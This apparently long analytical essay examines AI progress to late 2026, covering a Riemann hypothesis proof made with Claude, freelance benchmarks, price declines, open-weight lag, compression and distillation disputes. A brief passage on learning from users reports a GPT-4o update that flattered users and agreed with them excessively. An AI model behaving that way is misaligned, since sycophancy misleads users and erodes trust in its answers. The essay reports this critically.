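A problem that nobody has solved offers a different protection against memorisation, because the training text can't contain the answer. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the best-known example in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

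ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from a simple family of exceptions, Bernhard Riemann conjectured, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. It follows that prime numbers are distributed very evenly. The number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most about √x·log x.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. The work also proves the generalised hypothesis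 for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence that Claude can contribute new mathematics at the highest level, but not that it could have chosen the problem and found the approach without an expert.

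This goes beyond what Roitblat thought possible in early 2025. He argued that language models could report an insight people had already written about, but couldn't solve a problem that had no known answer and needed a new insight. Roitblat could still be right if the insight behind the proof was entirely Alpöge's, but that is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's description of the final stage. Claude's success is also relevant to Epoch AI's two worlds, because Claude models had been comparatively weak at advanced mathematics a year earlier. Developers can evidently remove such a weakness quickly, whether by improving a general ability or by working on mathematics in particular.

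A proof by a language model counts toward generality because the model belongs to a family that also writes software, translates and plays unfamiliar games. The proof alone can't establish breadth, since Deep Blue was also better than any person in one field, chess.

### Freelance work and other weak spots

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures something closer to ordinary employment. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional about eleven and a half hours. An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps by itself, receives the client's instructions and files. People then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

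The best agent managed this on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or poor-quality work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory preserved, managed about 21 per cent.

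The projects come from so many fields that a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is hard to explain as success at one narrow task. Still, the best model failed on nearly six projects in ten. The index also excludes physical work and work that depends on a long relationship with a client or team, so it doesn't measure how much of the economy AI could handle.

Reinforcement learning helps explain why models are so much better at proofs than at some freelance projects. Lean can reliably check any number of attempted proofs. No program can judge with the same certainty whether a client will like an architect's drawing. Developers can ask people or another model to judge, but people are slow and expensive, and a model may reward work that only looks good. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable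 tasks and on open-ended ones. Models have also been weak at open-ended AI research. If this explanation is right, models will keep improving fastest in the fields that are easiest to mark, and benchmarks will overstate their abilities, because a benchmark also needs an answer that somebody can mark.

### Strange intelligence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks people should expect this unevenness. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with Kevin Kelly that intelligence has no single scale on which AI could climb from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments, and nobody has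 a neutral way to weight them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. In one of their examples, image-recognition software mislabels a picture after researchers change it too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments that the software was responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Critics had earlier taken the errors as proof that it had learned nothing about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

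They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task and a high score on one test are equally weak evidence about whether a system has general intelligence. This applies to both Watson's answer of "Toronto" and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

Their argument also affects Kurzweil's sequence, in which a machine reaches human level and then passes it. They cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people waiting for a machine with ordinary human abilities could be caught off guard, since a system might far surpass people in many areas without ever resembling them. The human scores in the four-axis index support this view. The strong correlations among language models don't contradict it, because they come from comparisons between models, which may share the same strange pattern of strengths.

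Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as machines are designed differently from people. That doesn't follow just from machines being strange, because even a machine's weakest ability could be above the human level. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly an apparent human advantage can disappear, at least within one kind of task.

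### Have language models taken a real step?

Three tests can separate a step toward general intelligence from a first-step fallacy. Language models clearly pass the test of whether **the same method carries over to new tasks**. One design, trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, produces a single network that can translate, program and do mathematics, which no version of Deep Blue or Watson came close to doing.

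**Skill transfers without retraining**, though unevenly. Claude and GPT models have learned the rules of secret games while playing them, and Claude has helped to prove a theorem whose proof wasn't in any book. The drop in scores from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and the results on Witness show that transfer can still fail when a task looks different from those the model has practised. These failures make a model less general than its best scores suggest, but they don't make it narrow, because people's skills often fail to transfer too.

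It is less certain that language models **keep improving without redesign**. Ilić and Gignac found that general ability rose with the number of adjustable values in a model, steeply up to about ten billion and more gradually after that. Since then, developers have kept the neural network trained on text and added long reasoning, reinforcement learning and better ways to manage memory, whereas machine translation had to abandon its mechanical dictionaries. But part of the improvement came from new ideas and specialised training data, not only from running the same method on more computers.

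By these tests, today's best language models are general rather than narrow, but they still fail too many freelance projects to count as AGI. How they close that gap depends partly on which of Epoch AI's two worlds is closer to the truth. In the deep world, a better model improves even at work nobody trained it to do. In the contingent world, developers can still train models to do almost any work, but they have to pay for each new skill, so progress continues only while they keep spending.

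## How fast does the best AI reach home computers, phones and the cloud?

Most people use AI through the cloud, where a company can offer a new model to customers worldwide on the day it comes out. Price is then the main limit on how much they use it. People who want to run AI on a home computer or phone have to wait until somebody publishes a model small enough. This wait is a capability lag, the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) reaching a level of ability and a cheaper or freely available model matching it.

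### The price of a fixed ability

AI companies sell their models' output by the token, but a token from a better model is worth more. To compare prices fairly, researchers pick a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 did this for the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 286. The AI Index gave the period as roughly 18 months, which would mean a 43-fold fall per year, but the dates are 23 months apart, so the yearly fall was 19-fold.

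The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, found that prices fell more slowly at a lower level of ability. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached the same score for $0.06, a tenfold fall each year. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, so much of the saving came from using a far smaller model.

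How fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls depends heavily on the task. In 2025, Epoch AI compared six benchmarks and found yearly declines ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines covered only the most recent year, so they were the least certain to continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower range, 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an estimate in which the rate varied widely within mathematics, from 3.2-fold on a set of competition questions to 24.5-fold on another set of problems.

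Epoch AI's newest estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 got 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. The price of a new ability falls fastest at first, at a rate of 75-fold a year, but after two years the rate is under 5-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

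At 13-fold a year, the same money buys twice as much AI about every three months. In Kurzweil's forecast for Watson, that doubling took a little under a year. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing power, so cheaper hardware explains only part of the decline, as it did in chess. Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may also be lowering prices by paying part of customers' bills. Prices that fell for this reason could rise again.

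All these estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index like those statistical agencies use for ordinary goods, from 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. The prices of individual models fell by about 10 per cent a year, but quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52 per cent, because companies mostly leave an existing model's price alone and release a better model. Even the 52 per cent fall is far smaller than a 13-fold decline. Zhu's index reflects prices across the market, so a customer who wants the larger saving has to keep switching to whichever model is currently cheapest.

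Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. That price is the number of tokens used times the price per token, and reasoning models use many tokens. If a token costs half as much but the model uses three times as many, the task costs 50 per cent more. Zhu's index also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly rate by two thirds of the size of the quality-adjusted decline.

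### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run, while closed models stay on computers their owners control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

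| Ability | Estimate | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Working out furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average for the period since January 2026 and corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the difference in ability is larger than "four months" suggests. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week as Kimi, scored about 8 points more.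 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, so the estimate from May may be out of date.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. AISI also built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at its developer's listed price.

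AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had been catching up at hacking. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Open-weight models can already do damage. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

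### Why the lag is longer on private tests

The best open-weight models of 2026 are about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on benchmarks with public questions, and about 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. These estimates cover 17 benchmarks and measure the time between a closed model first passing a score and an open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was shortest around that time and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark. AISI found instead that the lag shrank, but it looked only at hacking.

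The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for the public tests. They may fail to remove the published questions from their training data, or keep adjusting a model until its scores on those questions rise. Neither helps much with unpublished questions. Large companies with closed models also have more varied training data and more paying customers, whose feedback covers a wider range of work.

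Some of the extra lag may come from the testing itself. People who run private benchmarks avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers' servers, so they rent the model from another provider, where a faulty installation can lower its scores. Companies with closed models have also had some access to supposedly private questions, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Still, the lag for everyday work is probably closer to the private figure, because a customer's own problem is more like a private question than a published one.

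### Making a large model small

A downloaded model is useful only on a machine that can hold it. Its parameters take up

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8.

A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 2 gigabytes of memory (4 × 4 / 8). At 16 bits, a common precision for newly trained models, it would need 8 gigabytes, which is all the memory many phones have. The phone's operating system, its other apps and the model's record of the conversation also need memory.

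| Parameters | Example | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Where the 4-bit version fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Hunyuan 4B | 8 GB | 2 GB | A recent phone |
| 32 billion | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | A gaming card with 32 GB |
| 235 billion | Qwen3-235B | 470 GB | 118 GB | At least four such cards |
| 1 trillion | Qwen3-Max | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A data-centre server |

**Quantisation** stores each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups and rounds each one to the nearest step on its group's scale. If the numbers in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7, for example, the steps can be 0.1 apart, and the software stores 0.234 as 2 and reads it back as 0.2. It also stores each group's step size, which takes a little extra memory. The network adds up thousands of these numbers at a time, so many of the rounding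 errors cancel out, and a model usually loses little ability at 4 bits.

Coarser steps do more harm, but developers are trying them. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) describes work on 1.58-bit quantisation, which limits each parameter to three values (log₂ 3 is about 1.58). It also mentions pruning, which deletes the parameters that contribute least.

**Distillation** trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but a teacher supplies a probability for every possible word. If the teacher gives word i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, training reduces the sum over all words

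−Σ pᵢ·log qᵢ.

Suppose a sentence begins "She ordered a cup of" and continues with "tea". The teacher might give "coffee" a probability of 50 per cent, "tea" 40 per cent and "gravel" almost nothing, so the student learns about all three words from one example.

Developers can also train the student on answers the teacher has written, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025. Qwen2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond. A version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62 per cent with the same number of parameters. This method works on any model whose answers people can collect, which is why American companies object when Chinese companies use it on American models.

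**Activating only part of the network** saves computation but not memory. Designers divide much of the network into blocks, known as experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token, so it does less than a tenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. The next token may need different blocks, so the computer still has to keep all of them ready.

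Using fewer parameters also makes a model faster, because the chip has to read every active parameter from memory to produce a token. TrendForce names memory speed as one of the main limits on running such models. A phone that can read 60 gigabytes a second could produce at most 30 tokens a second with a 2-gigabyte model.

### What runs on a gaming card or a phone

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost just under $2,500. Epoch AI's list of findings through October 2026 has no newer estimate for gaming cards, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a later example. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which fits on such a card when stored at 4 bits per parameter, did about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, a leading model of July 2025, despite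 having nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this by carefully selecting their training data and removing duplicates.

Phones need smaller models. Apple's 2025 model for the iPhone has about 3 billion parameters and stores most of them at 2 bits each, which takes roughly 0.75 gigabytes. The scores Epoch AI collected in August 2025 include two models that could fit on a phone with enough memory, Hunyuan 4B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1.

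| Model | Year | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 18% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (closed) | 2024 | Not public | 60% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1's student, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 61% | 52% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 2025 | Not public | 85% | 87% |

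Hunyuan 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, matched a leading closed model from ten months earlier on GPQA Diamond but scored 25 points below it on MMLU-Pro. The small model still lacked much of the older model's ability, though the GPQA Diamond result alone would suggest that the best AI reached phones in less than a year. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in real use than their scores indicate. Small models also have less room to store facts, however well they reason.

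Phones hold much smaller models than gaming cards do, so they are probably further behind the best AI. The lag for gaming cards therefore gives a rough upper limit on what a phone can do by itself at the end of 2026. The longest lag in Epoch AI's estimate for gaming cards is 12 months. If phones had the same lag, they would now match Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025. That is 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A phone can still use a frontier model through the cloud if it has a connection and the owner or an advertiser pays.

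Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded from the gaming-card estimate that any ability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, and that this makes AI harder to regulate. That seems right for people, including criminals, who are willing to buy a powerful graphics card or rent a server. It is too optimistic for people who only have a phone or a cheap laptop, and the results on private tests suggest that a year is often too short.

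### What stays in the data centre

Outsiders can measure a lag only from when they can test the closed model. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months, but the public is ten months behind the laboratory. Models that are never released are missing from these comparisons unless outside testers such as AISI get access to them.

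Training also stays in the data centre. The largest training run known to Epoch AI when it compiled its figures was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A gaming card doing 100 trillion calculations a second would take around 160,000 years to repeat it. Open-weight developers use less computation, but even Kimi K2.5, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, would take the same card about 1,800 years. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35 billion.

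Training runs are only part of the expense. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering customers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its developer's experiments but can't run the next ones.

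Large teams of agents also need data centres. Agents that use the same model can share one copy of its parameters, but each needs its own memory for its task. Suppose a gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, the model takes 16 and each agent needs 2. The card can hold eight agents, and they slow one another down. Electricity is often the scarce resource in data centres, so Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, now measures how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

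According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents grew faster because it also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which have improved more than calculating speed in newer hardware. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) takes account of all three.

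Epoch AI has also estimated that up to nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Frontier models need more computing power per agent, so the same chips could run far fewer agents. In June, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, companies will have to decide which customers can use the best models, even as the price of last year's abilities keeps falling.

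## Does mass use make the best systems better?

Kevin Kelly claims that an AI gets smarter as more people use it. If he is right, the spread of AI is a cause of progress. Users could pay for the next model, supply data to train it, make its chips cheaper, or show its makers what to build. The evidence is much stronger for the first of these than for the other three.

### Sales and expected sales

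Anthropic's accounts show how customers took over much of the bill from investors.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | About $940 million | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Just under $0.60 |

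Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the revenue up to mid-2026 from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The third-quarter revenue comes from Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, and the costs for 2023 and the third quarter come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

In 2023, then, customers paid for less than a tenth of Anthropic's computing. Investors paid for most of the rest because they expected large sales later. They were still paying in advance in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic raised $110.8 billion, nearly seven times its revenue for those months. Much of its computing goes into new models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers.

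OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its adjusted losses grew, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below plan. ChatGPT has long had many more users than Claude, yet Anthropic earned two thirds more than OpenAI in the third quarter, largely from programmers and businesses, so revenue evidently depends less on the number of users than on what they will pay for.

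Most of the chips belong to cloud companies, which rent them to the laboratories. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reached nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which uses the companies' filings. In June, Epoch AI reported that the five companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to a trend that would bring $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. About three quarters of the 2026 spending is for AI, according to an estimate by the research firm CreditSights that Silicon Canals cites.

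Even the AI share goes mostly to uses other than the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, used about half of its chips to choose posts and adverts. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the total. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

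For now, demand gives the cloud companies a reason to keep building. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. It bases its estimate of capacity on how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, and arrives at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains. It puts demand at 200 million to 4 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether a shortage had begun, but at the estimated growth rates demand roughly triples relative to supply each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending on computing keeps rising although each unit gets cheaper, as Quiggin's argument implies it will when the elasticity of demand is above one.

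When chips are scarce, serving users also leaves less computing power for research, because a chip that is answering questions can't train a model at the same time. OpenAI used most of its computing power for research in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the split was roughly even in 2025. Research can still gain computing power while its share falls, as long as the total grows fast enough. If a laboratory's computing power quadruples while research's share falls from two thirds to a half, researchers have three times as much as before.

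### What laboratories learn from users

A language model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. A conversation can improve the model only if the company saves the conversation and trains on it later.

Before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI used requests that customers had typed into an earlier model to train a better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of these requests and ranked the model's own answers to others. After training on this material, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The training took only tens of thousands of requests. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, enough to supply that many every few seconds. Mass use therefore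 mostly gives laboratories more of the kind of data they already have.

Coding sessions are more useful for training than ordinary chats because programmers show what they think of a suggestion by accepting or rejecting it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model on these reactions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day, so it could test a new version and collect fresh reactions within hours. But the model had learned when to make a suggestion, which is a much narrower skill than programming.

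Users' approval can also be a bad guide. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o partly using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

The amount of use does not determine a model's quality. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users, yet the company's Llama 4 models, released the month before, were a disappointment. Claude was already a favourite of programmers by August 2025, although Anthropic had not normally trained on its customers' chats until then. Anthropic still excludes business customers' chats by default.

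Laboratories have other sources of training data, including answers written by their own models and problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by training a model that had already learned from text only on problems of this second kind. That stage of training used no conversations from users, and it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Such problems are scarce in fields like design, where users' reactions could be the best available evidence of quality. Mass use probably adds most in those fields, but the companies publish little that would show how much.

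### Volume and the price of chips

Manufacturers often find that each doubling of total production lowers the cost per unit by a fixed percentage, as engineers correct mistakes and spread the cost of design over more units. This is called Wright's law. If N is the number of units made so far, then

cost per unit = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are constants. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Suppose that growth in volume caused all of this improvement. Then 3^b = 1.3, which makes b about 0.24, and each doubling lowers the cost by about 15 per cent. An industry that had built half as much would be paying about 18 per cent more for the same computing power.

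That is a modest effect for such a large change in demand, and the true effect may be smaller. When production and cost-effectiveness both grow exponentially, the formula fits the data even if the two are unrelated. The chips might have improved because of research that companies would have done anyway.

AI did benefit from a mass market earlier, but that market was for gaming hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made neural networks popular again. Millions of people had funded the development of those cards by buying them for better graphics, and hardly any of them were using AI.

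In the short run, extra demand makes hardware more expensive. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Alderson, a software blogger, notes that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects the shortage to ease only when many new factories open in 2028. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more.

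### Ideas from outside

Public access lets outsiders discover abilities that a model's makers have missed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022), a team from the University of Tokyo and Google, tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold to the public. When they added "Let's think step by step" to one set of arithmetic questions, the model's accuracy rose from 18 to 79 per cent. Laboratories later trained models to reason this way without being told to. However, other Google researchers had published a similar method months earlier, so the laboratories would probably have arrived at it without the public's help.

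Outsiders also influence what laboratories aim for. In 2023 researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a test of real bugs that programmers had reported in public software. The best model fixed about 2 per cent of them at first, and OpenAI and Anthropic later used versions of the test to measure their progress. The start-up Cognition demonstrated Devin, an AI agent for programming, in March 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's Claude Code went on general release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since added more than $65 billion a year in sales.

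Outsiders can learn more from open-weight models, because anyone can download and study them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a method invented at DeepSeek for compressing the model's record of a conversation. Closed laboratories no longer publish their designs, so outsiders don't know how many such methods those laboratories have adopted.

A few thousand researchers and programmers with access to the models could have made all of these contributions, so none of them needed hundreds of millions of users.

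### Copying the best model

When anyone can use a model, competitors can copy from it by opening accounts and collecting its answers for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Fast copying reduces the reward for building the next model. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a competitor matches it, after which it earns no profit. The company gains $3 billion if its lead lasts nine months but loses $2 billion if it lasts four, and investors who expect the shorter lead won't fund the model. Cloutier and colleagues divide the years since 2022 into three periods, each beginning with a new kind of closed model, and find that open-weight developers caught up in about half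 the time in each period as in the one before.

In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach expects this to ruin the laboratories' margins. He compares them to American steelmakers, who gave up the cheapest products to small new mills in the 1960s and then lost the better ones one by one. He says customers can change AI suppliers by editing two lines of code. For models he considers comparable, Alibaba charged 10 cents per million input tokens and Anthropic charged $3.

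So far, Anthropic's results contradict Dubach. When he wrote, early in 2026, people expected the company to start generating cash in 2027 or 2028, but it generated $3.9 billion from its operations in the first half of 2026. Customers seem willing to pay extra for the newest model even when a cheaper one does well on tests. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they chose.

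Copying can speed up the leaders, because a company whose latest model has cheap imitators has to release a better one to keep its prices up. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days up to 2024. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that British companies innovated more as competition increased, up to a point, and less beyond it. Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have reached that point yet.

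### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice.

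In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers this use of US models the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Moonshot's need for chips supports the second view. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips. A company that mainly trained on copied answers would still need some computing power, but far less for experiments, so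 losing the chips would delay it less.

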